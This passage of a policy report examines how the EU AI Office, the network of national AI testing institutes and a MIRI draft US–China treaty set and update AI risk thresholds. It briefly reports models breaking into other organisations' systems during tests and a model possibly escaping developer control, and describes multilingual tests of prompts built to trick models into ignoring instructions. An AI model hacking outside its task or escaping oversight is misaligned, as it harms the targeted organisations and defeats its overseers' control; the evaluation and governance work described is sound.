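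The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can reject a company's choices. If a company set its cyber tier so high that no model would ever reach it, or gave its model only one attempt at each task, the Office could find that the company had not properly assessed the risk. It could then demand more tests or stronger safeguards. But without a common threshold, the Office has to show why each company's tier is wrong, and the company will usually know its model better than the Office does.

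### When the Commission tests a model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation if a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, but does not need its consent. It can also appoint outside experts.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an evaluation. Article 90 lets it send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, but it would have to justify ignoring its own experts if the model later caused harm. No alert appears to have become public.

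*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the European Commission demand access to everything the developer's own employees can use, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of the tests, which would help keep the test items secret. A dishonest developer might still log the tests, but it would be defying a binding decision.

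The Commission also controls who does the testing. Before it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object in writing that an expert lacks the required independence or skills, but it cannot veto the appointment, whereas OpenAI often can under its own agreements with assessors.

Member states had more influence over these rules than they would have over a new threshold. The Commission adopted the rules as an implementing act, so a committee of national officials first gave an opinion, which was favourable. However, the rules cover only access, experts and legal procedure. The Commission still chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring for each evaluation.

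In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening full proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. It must give the company at least 21 days to answer its findings before imposing a fine.

### The first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order safeguards and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff discuss a company's risk assessments with it, and to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

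The AI Office first used the formal powers in late August, when it sent requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

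OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned about safety after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both had briefed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Punto Informatico adds that the Office was following advice from the scientific panel. By the start of December, no fine, recall or formal evaluation under Article 92 appears to have followed.

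The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But a right to test a model is of limited use if the developer's home government can cut off access. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. If the Commission demands access that the home government forbids, the company cannot obey both. The Commission could bar the model from the European market, but it would still not know what the model can do.

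### Criticism and replies

The summer's break-ins happened during testing, and critics disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers models at that stage. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research and testing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's market. Another official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so once a model had escaped and affected the market. Under either account, the Commission seems able to apply the rules only after something has gone wrong. Judges may eventually have to decide whether the Act applies even then.

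Another concern is the AI Office's staff of about 125, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks. The Commission added 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser. That will help with a few evaluations, but the Office also has to examine a different set of risk tiers for each developer, and common thresholds would reduce that work.

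Researchers and civil society groups worry that the Commission will hesitate to use its powers. In an open letter before enforcement began, they urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Regnier responded that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced companies to give regulators information, though he did not say what information.

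The United States also puts political pressure on the EU. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price". Recalling an American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. That risk could make the Commission cautious about enforcement, even though the United States has no vote on the threshold.

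### Could rival powers accept the same procedure?

EU governments can tolerate a drafter this powerful because they already share institutions that check it. Their citizens elect the Parliament that can reject a new threshold, their ministers sit in the Council, and a government that loses can go to a court whose rulings it normally obeys. The United States and China share no parliament, and neither would likely let a common court decide whether its leading company may release a model.

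The EU's members also have less to lose from a stricter rule, because most of the companies above the threshold are American. France, where Mistral is based, has more at stake than most members, but it does not host most of the industry.

If the invented regime copied the EU's rule, the secretariat would adopt a new threshold and the conference would have three months to stop it. Under the Council's 72 per cent requirement, 15 of the twenty states would have to object. The two host states would need 13 others to join them, but the others build hardly any models and might welcome a stricter threshold. Giving each host the right to stop the change alone would restore the veto the procedure was meant to avoid.

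The hosts might accept a narrower power. The treaty could let the secretariat move the threshold only between four and eight networks, and the power could lapse after five years unless both hosts expressly renewed it. The EU's delegation renews automatically unless someone objects, which suits states that expect to remain in the same union. Rivals would probably want to see how the secretariat had used the power before extending it. The treaty would also have to specify which threshold applied if a host refused to renew.

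## Joint tests by national AI institutes

The European Commission can change its threshold because 27 governments have accepted that power in law. The government institutes that test AI models have signed no comparable agreement with one another, but they have run three joint tests since 2024. Their reports describe how competent laboratories, working together, got different scores from the same model.

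### How ten institutes agree

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten were still members when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the same ten in November.

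After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "Safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members said they would concentrate on the science of measurement.

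The network appears to have no founding treaty and no voting rule. Its members compare methods and publish the points that none of them dispute. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight areas of consensus and five open questions they published after San Diego. They agreed, for example, that testers should state a test's purpose before running it. They could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, so they listed that as an open question.

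An institute that objects to a point can therefore keep it out of the common text. It can also stay out of a joint exercise, as the United States did with the third, or continue testing as it did before, because nothing the network publishes binds its members.

### The same maths test in three laboratories

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the three institutes used three public tests and met weekly to compare results. They knew that two of the tests were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to learn how to test together.

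The two tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short texts. Some of the SQuAD2.0 questions can't be answered from the text, which tests whether the model makes things up. The SQuAD2.0 score, F1, combines the share of words in the model's answer that are correct with the share of words in the correct answer that the model gave. If the correct answer has two words and the model gives both along with two wrong ones, the shares are 50 and 100 per cent and F1 is 67.

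| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint checks | SQuAD2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | no change reported | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | no change reported | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The Singaporean and American teams gave the model the same eight worked examples, but their first maths scores were 6.5 points apart. After exchanging code and records of the model's output, the British, American and Singaporean teams traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's answers and different software methods for extracting the final answer from the text. A limit that is too low can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, and faulty extraction can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. After the teams corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British and American scores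 stayed 1.6 points apart, and their margins of error do not overlap. The British team had apparently used different worked examples, which may explain the remaining gap.

The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0, by contrast, arose because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, so the teams published all three scores and discussed the trade-offs. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it in the American team's test but not in the other two.

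The US institute ran the third test, MMMLU, alone. It covers fourteen languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, and this may explain part of the gap.

### Translators, annotators and machine judges

For the second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led tests of whether a model's safeguards work in ten languages. The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing collections, one of them Japanese, and translated them from English into up to nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin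 on their own systems.

A third model scored every response from the two tested models as acceptable or not, and then people at the institutes scored the same responses in the languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human scorers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in one category of harm.

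The machine judge disagreed with the human scorers on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, a response began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. One prompt was a question about whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what such a test requires. The judge accepted this response, but the human scorer rejected it.

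Human scorers also disagreed with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier scores. Some disagreements arose from differences in national law. Canada's institute scored the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there and a refusal would have been overly cautious.

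In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of personal information. The institutes adapted most of the 156 tasks from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, phishing and impersonation. They tested two unnamed models in nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent.

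A pass rate from this exercise is hard to read as a measure of safety, because unsafe behaviour and poor tool use both lowered it. An agent passed a harmful task only by refusing it outright, but it could fail a harmless one by refusing or by using its tools badly. The sample was also small. If an agent passes 46 per cent of 156 tasks in one language, the margin of error from chance alone is about eight percentage points either way.

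Translation also introduced errors. Translators had to change the tools as well as the instructions, and sometimes a name was translated in the task but left in English in the tool, so the agent looked for something that did not exist. Staff checked the translations by hand but could not test all of the roughly one thousand translated tools.

The gap between machine and human scoring was wider than in February. Two machine judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The machines were generally more lenient than people, though stricter in Mandarin. South Korea's institute found that one large model did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family. It could not say whether the larger model was less safe or the judge had mislabelled its behaviour.

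### Which settings mattered

Before the cyber tests of February 2025, the institutes agreed on prompts and settings and used a single software framework, Britain's Inspect. They could compare results much faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

In July 2025 the British, Australian and EU institutes first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each of 119 hacking exercises, to make sure that their set-ups matched. Then each changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues report that new prompts made no significant difference, although changing the prompts had earlier moved the SQuAD2.0 score by several points. One model ran out of its text allowance in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder set of exercises, but doubling the allowance hardly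 helped, because the model had been using the text unproductively.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made one of the two models perform worse but not the other. The second model had further settings that limited randomness, which probably prevented a decline. Requiring every laboratory to use the same temperature would therefore not give both models the same conditions.

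The number of attempts mattered for a different reason. One model solved 45 of the 79 exercises in the easier set in some attempts but not in others. All 45 count as solved if one success is enough, but none do if every attempt must succeed. How many attempts must succeed is a decision about what to measure, like METR's rules on cheating and the ARC Prize Foundation's choice of harness, so more careful testing cannot settle it.

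| Difference | Main cause | What the institutes did |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores 6.5 points apart | Length limits and extraction of answers | Settled it by sharing code and output |
| Reading scores 9.4 points apart | Effort put into prompts | Published all three scores |
| Incompatible set-ups for cyber tests | Different software and prompts | Settled it with one framework and an agreed baseline |
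| Machine and human scorers disagree | Warnings followed by harmful help, unclear tasks | Let the human score count and left the machine's errors open |
| Agents fail on translated tasks | Names that differ between task and tool | Corrected some by hand |
| Scorers disagree on what is harmful | Law, culture and judgement | Discussed it and left hard cases open |

The institutes settled the differences that came from faulty or mismatched equipment. They mostly just recorded their disagreements about how hard to push a model and what counts as harm.

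### Who writes the scoring guide

Members don't vote on methods, so the institute that does most of the work decides a great deal. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three. In the multilingual tests, members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the scoring guide that put them into practice.

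Kenya's role grew from scoring Kiswahili responses in the second exercise to writing tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading any part of it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. Canada, which is much richer, has no record of running one in any exercise either, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The reports do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

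The machine judges were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili. Under this division of labour, the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the judges. India is not a member, though the institutes tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

### The guidance of July 2026

No joint exercise after July 2025 appears to be public. The members worked instead on written guidance. Their first agreed document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July 2026, about seven months after the San Diego meeting. That is quick by treaty standards, but the document imposes no duties.

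The guidance partly resolves the dispute over the reading test. Testers should always score different models by the same criteria, but they may vary how they prompt a model according to their purpose, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's capabilities. The American and British teams could therefore both have followed good practice, provided each explained what it was trying to find out. This is sensible advice for independent testers, but under a treaty someone would have to choose the purpose for all testers.

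The institutes also recommend that testers improve their prompts on one group of questions and report the score on another. Otherwise a tester may find prompts that happen to suit those questions and overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, the institutes suggest using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to improve the prompts and the rest for the final test. They also recommend checking machine judges against human scores on a representative sample, which addresses the problem found in Japanese and Telugu, but they set no maximum rate of disagreement.

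The guidance covers only existing tests that software can score. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. These tests matter most for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it sets no capability threshold. The members plan to address agents next.

The United States had a head start in drafting the guidance, which builds on a document that CAISI, the American institute, had opened for public comment until the end of March 2026. In February, CAISI (2026) noted that the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of its own work and promised to keep advocating American interests there. In a body without votes, an institute that brings a finished draft probably has more influence than a formal right to propose one would give it.

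### The thresholds promised in Seoul

Governments had set a more ambitious goal before the network existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they shared the goal of identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They intended to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

No common threshold appears to have followed. When the network presented its second exercise in Paris, it warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release. Sixteen companies had also promised in Seoul to define their own thresholds, and thresholds still exist mainly in company frameworks, even under the EU's AI Act.

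The institutes were poorly placed to keep the ministers' promise on thresholds. Choosing a threshold is a political judgement, and nothing in the network's published work suggests that governments authorised the institutes to make it. The ministers also set no procedure for choosing among proposals, so any government could let the matter drop without voting against anything.

### China outside the network

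China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement and does not belong to the network. Belfield noted in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had committed to creating its own institute. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but there is no record of it taking part in the joint exercises.

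The main official channel is therefore the dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked in November of sharing test methods. By the start of December, however, neither government appeared to have published an agenda that included joint tests, and there was no public sign that they had discussed a common threshold.

### From partners to rivals

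Some of the institutes' methods would also work between rival countries. An American and a Chinese laboratory could both run a public test on a downloadable model without revealing any secrets. A third laboratory could repeat the test, so either one would risk being caught if it made up its results.

If the American and Chinese laboratories' scores differed, each could rerun the test with the other's prompts and settings. Suppose the Americans first get 83 and the Chinese 73. If both laboratories then get 83 with the American prompts and 73 with the Chinese ones, the prompts explain the gap, and the governments have to choose which prompts to use. If the Chinese laboratory gets 73 with either set of prompts, something in its equipment is probably lowering the score, and the two teams can look for it together.

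That exercise would build useful habits, but it would show little about the most dangerous abilities. The three institutes corrected their maths scores by exchanging code and complete records of the model's output. In a secret test of hacking or weapons knowledge, sharing those records would reveal the test items. Rivals also could not simply download many of each other's leading models to repeat the test.

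The institutes also had little reason to defend a wrong number, because no company's product depended on the results. Singapore lost nothing when its score rose from 89.9 to 96.2. If a threshold of 95 had decided whether a Singaporean company could sell the model, Singapore's government would have had a motive to keep the lower score and question the other institutes' methods. The exercises cannot show how testing laboratories behave under that pressure.

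Belfield proposes that cooperation among allies in the network could grow into an international AI agency that monitors national regulation of frontier models. The network's members learned to run comparable tests within a few months, which gives the idea some support. But if China joined such an agency later, others would already have written the scoring guides, software and drafts. Kenya has worked within the network on those terms, but China has its own leading AI companies to protect and would almost certainly demand a share in writing the test instruments before it accepted their results.

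## A draft US–China agreement with a veto over its technical body

In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This model agreement would give the United States and China an equal say over limits on AI training and let each block the other. It has no official standing, and its drafters concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They want states to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft's fifteen articles are detailed enough to show how a threshold would change and who could stop it.

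### Three limits on computation

The agreement would limit the computation that developers use to train a model, rather than the abilities the model shows in a test. Its thresholds count floating-point operations (FLOP), as the EU's does:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, states ban the training run.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, they ban further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a government must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.

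The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, which does not trigger a ban. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The drafters, who call their figures guesses, set the limit below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous, because better algorithms could make models dangerous with less compute.

The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they want to stop a dangerous model before anyone can test it, so they limit computation instead. Inspectors can enforce that limit by monitoring the chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. States would have to keep any larger group of chips in monitored facilities.

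Tests have a supporting role in the draft agreement. The technical body can test models trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. It can also pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, but the draft doesn't set a score that would trigger a pause.

### The Council and the technical body

Article III sets up an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. The Council sets policy and the budget and appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. It acts only by consensus, so either country can block a candidate, and presumably a second term, but neither can dismiss a Director-General without the other's agreement.

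The technical body proposes changes to definitions and inspection methods through the Director-General, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions. Article III makes no exception for a member with a stake in the outcome, so the United States could apparently veto a pause that the body imposed on an American company's training run.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a FLOP threshold, the number of chips allowed outside monitored facilities, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

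### In force until vetoed, or only once approved?

The draft is ambiguous about when an ordinary change takes effect. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that they take effect only after approval. Under Article XIV, the body "may change" definitions subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change binds everyone unless a member acts. MIRI's *Summary* describes the procedure the second way.

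That second reading fits poorly with the emergency rule. If an ordinary change took effect at once and lasted until a member vetoed it, it would be stronger than an emergency change, and no Director-General would have a reason to declare an emergency. The two rules are consistent only if ordinary changes wait while members consider a veto, but the draft doesn't say how long that wait would be. It also doesn't say whether a member can veto a threshold that has been in force for a year, or which threshold would apply after such a veto.

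Both readings give the same result when a member openly objects, but they differ when a member does nothing. Suppose Beijing stops answering the technical body during a diplomatic crisis. If changes bind until vetoed, a stricter threshold takes effect anyway, but if they need approval, the old one stays until Beijing responds. The drafters could settle this in one sentence, for example with a tacit acceptance rule that makes a change binding after thirty days unless at least one Council member vetoes it in writing.

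In a note on Article XIV, the drafters claim that the agreement can withstand pressure to relax thresholds because doing so requires consensus in the Council. But the articles do not distinguish between relaxing a threshold and tightening it. A rule requiring both powers to approve looser thresholds, while letting stricter ones take effect unless vetoed, would suit the drafters' aims well, but they would have to write it into Article III.

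### The earlier draft and its majority votes

The same project's earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same three computation limits but very different voting rules. It would create an international agency modelled largely on the OPCW. Each party would have one vote in a conference of all parties. The Executive Council would have fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two-year terms.

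This Council would first seek consensus on a technical change. If members did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could lower the threshold for every party even if the United States and China both voted against it. The Council would need a two-thirds vote to grant exceptions for larger training runs, such as those for medical technology. Amendments to the main text would fail if any party rejected them.

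| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a new threshold | Secretariat, through its Director-General | Technical body, through its Director-General |
| Who approves it | Council of fifteen, by consensus or majority | Both Council members, or nobody if changes bind until vetoed |
| What one objector can do | Force a vote after 24 hours | Block it if on the Council, otherwise only argue |
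| How long it takes | About a day once the Council considers it | No deadline; emergency changes bind at once for thirty days |

The drafts also have different rules for approving individual training runs. Under the earlier draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead if the agency had not responded within thirty days, though the agency could extend that deadline. Under the later draft, such a run cannot start until both inspectors have signed, so it is blocked if either does not respond.

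One reason the drafters give for a small Council is that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent. This is true when the two powers agree, since they could set a new threshold in one meeting. But a Council of two can do nothing when its members disagree, whereas a Council of fifteen can still vote.

### What happens to a blocked threshold

Suppose that two years after the agreement takes effect, the technical body proposes cutting the main limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP because algorithms have improved. The United States accepts, but China vetoes the cut because it expects its companies to lose more than American ones. The Director-General could still impose the cut as an emergency measure, and Chinese developers would stop their larger runs for thirty days and then resume. It is unclear whether China could veto the measure during those thirty days, or whether the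 Director-General could declare a new emergency when they end. If the Director-General could keep declaring emergencies, the veto would have little effect.

Now suppose the technical body proposes raising the limit to 10^25 because researchers have found a convincing way to control larger models. American companies are ready to train them but Chinese companies are not, so China vetoes this proposal too, and the limit stays at 10^24.

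On paper the two vetoes have the same effect, but the number they preserve does not keep its meaning. *An International Agreement* relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP after two years to train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 at the start:

| Years after the start | What 10^24 FLOP can buy, in FLOP at the start | Limit needed to keep the original strictness |
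|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

China's first veto therefore lets the real limit rise threefold every year, although no government has voted for that. Its second veto only postpones the relaxation by about two years and a month, when a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 FLOP at the time of the veto. The reporting threshold weakens in the same way. After a little more than four years, a run just under 10^22 FLOP, too small to report, could match a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start.

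The drafters cite a precedent for numerical caps, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was in 1974, so the limit did not need updating.

To slow the drift, the draft bans research into better training algorithms. If the ban held improvement to 20 per cent a year, training with 10^24 FLOP after two years would be equivalent to training with only 1.44 times as much computation at the start, and a blocked update would do limited harm for a while. But the drafters accept that some progress may be impossible to stop, and progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The boundaries of banned research are also subject to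 the veto, so a single member could block both remedies.

A frozen list of permitted techniques has the opposite effect, making the rule stricter relative to what researchers know how to do. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. If one power vetoes an addition, the new method remains off limits for those runs.

The drafters could make the computation limit behave more like the whitelist by scheduling cuts in advance, as the original Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. For example, the limit could fall by two thirds every year unless both powers agreed otherwise. A veto would then keep the scheduled cuts in place. The limit might become needlessly strict, but for drafters who fear human extinction, that is a better risk to take than a limit that is too loose.

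### A capability threshold under the same veto

The invented regime's cyber threshold would age differently, because a model that can take over six of the twenty test networks has that ability whether its developer used 10^24 FLOP or 10^23. If a host state vetoed a change to the threshold, taking over six networks would still indicate roughly the same danger, provided the rest of the test remained sound.

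A veto could also make the rest of the test unsound. The easiest part to freeze is elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out a model's capabilities. Suppose the rules specify the hacking tools of 2026. In 2028 a model takes over four networks with those tools and passes, although criminals with newer tools could use it to take over nine. The drafters warn that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. A government that wanted its company's model to pass could veto the new tools and truthfully say that it hadn't changed the threshold.

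A test with a frozen specification would exaggerate the danger to real networks if its simulated networks kept the software of 2026 while companies improved their defences, and would understate it if attackers had moved on to targets that the specification left out. If a power blocked a new test for biological weapons, that risk would have no threshold.

If test items leaked, the technical body would need to replace the networks quickly, but each power could veto the replacements and would probably want to inspect them first. Article XIII of the draft lets the technical body choose its test methods and give governments only a summary of the results, but Article X requires it to give Washington and Beijing all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered. Both articles may be workable while compliance depends on counting operations. If compliance depended on a test score, the technical body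 might have to hand over full records of the tests, which would reveal the items. Drafters of a capability threshold would need to exempt test items from both Article X and the veto.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers capability limits possible in principle and expects that states would not need to relax them over time, because the limits would measure the danger directly. But Finke points out that no one has yet defined capability levels that hold up against a developer trying to game them. Governments would also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. They could keep a computation limit as an early warning and add capability tests for models below it, but a veto over both would let one power block updates to either.

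### The case for a veto

Each power would probably refuse to join without a veto, like the host states in the invented regime, and the agreement would achieve little without both powers. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, other developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. The drafters also argue that careful review protects the public from overzealous restrictions that bring little benefit.

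MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. On this view, the United States and China would put their rivalry aside once they saw superintelligence as a comparable threat.

The comparison better explains why the two powers might sign an agreement than why they would keep agreeing on updates to it. The essay notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and it imagines a world in which one government is fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal and the other is less convinced. The less convinced government could then veto every tighter limit the other wanted. It might also become even less convinced over time, because limits that worked would mean fewer alarming models.

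### Deadlock, bargaining and exclusion

The agreement has no tie-break if the two powers disagree. A review conference meets every three years, but only the Council can adopt an amendment. The Council also needs consensus to approve an inspection of a suspected site or, it seems, to find that a state has broken the rules, so either power can block both when it is under suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of its Executive Council votes to stop it.

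The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this. As a last resort, Article XII permits sabotage or military strikes against a project aimed at building superintelligence. Article I bans activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, much as the general-purpose criterion bans chemical weapons that are on no list. If an update to the threshold were blocked, a government that considered the existing one dangerously loose might argue that a rival's training run below it still violated Article I, and that it had the right to sabotage or attack the project on its own.

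The veto also encourages governments to bargain over technical findings. Beijing could accept that the evidence supported a cut and still withhold its consent until Washington loosened its export controls on chips. The draft has no specific provision to prevent this. Its secrecy rules might make such bargaining easier, because the details of tests remain confidential unless the Director-General decides that releasing them may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. An agreement could at least require the technical body to publish each proposed number with a summary of the evidence, and require a vetoing government to give written reasons within thirty days. These requirements would not stop a determined government, but they would make the veto more embarrassing to use.

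Other states have the most to complain about, because they have no vote on thresholds and Council members can amend the entire agreement for everyone without further ratification. The Vienna Convention would by default let each state refuse such an amendment, but under this agreement a state that disagreed could only leave, with twelve months' notice. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspections.

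The drafters reply that the two leading powers would have outsized influence whatever the terms. Other states may join the Council's debates by invitation. Those that sign can buy AI chips that outsiders would struggle to get, and they pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council members fund. The Council can also expand.

But each new member would bring another veto. If each member independently accepted nine proposals in ten, a Council of two would adopt 81 per cent of them, a Council of five 59 per cent and a Council of fifteen 21 per cent. Governments do not decide independently, so the real figures would differ, but a larger Council with a veto for each member would almost certainly update its rules less often. The earlier draft could have fifteen members because it let them outvote one another.

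### Who decides when to relax the limits

The MIRI drafters expect states to lift the limits eventually. They suggest possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the next models. But they leave the decision to the Council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place even if everyone else thought the conditions had been met.

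Finke concentrates on this decision. The proposal assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training computation, and it defines a "relaxation condition" as one that must hold before they raise the limit. Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. The treaties contained time limits and rules on withdrawal, but none specified what would have to be true for the treaty to have served its purpose.

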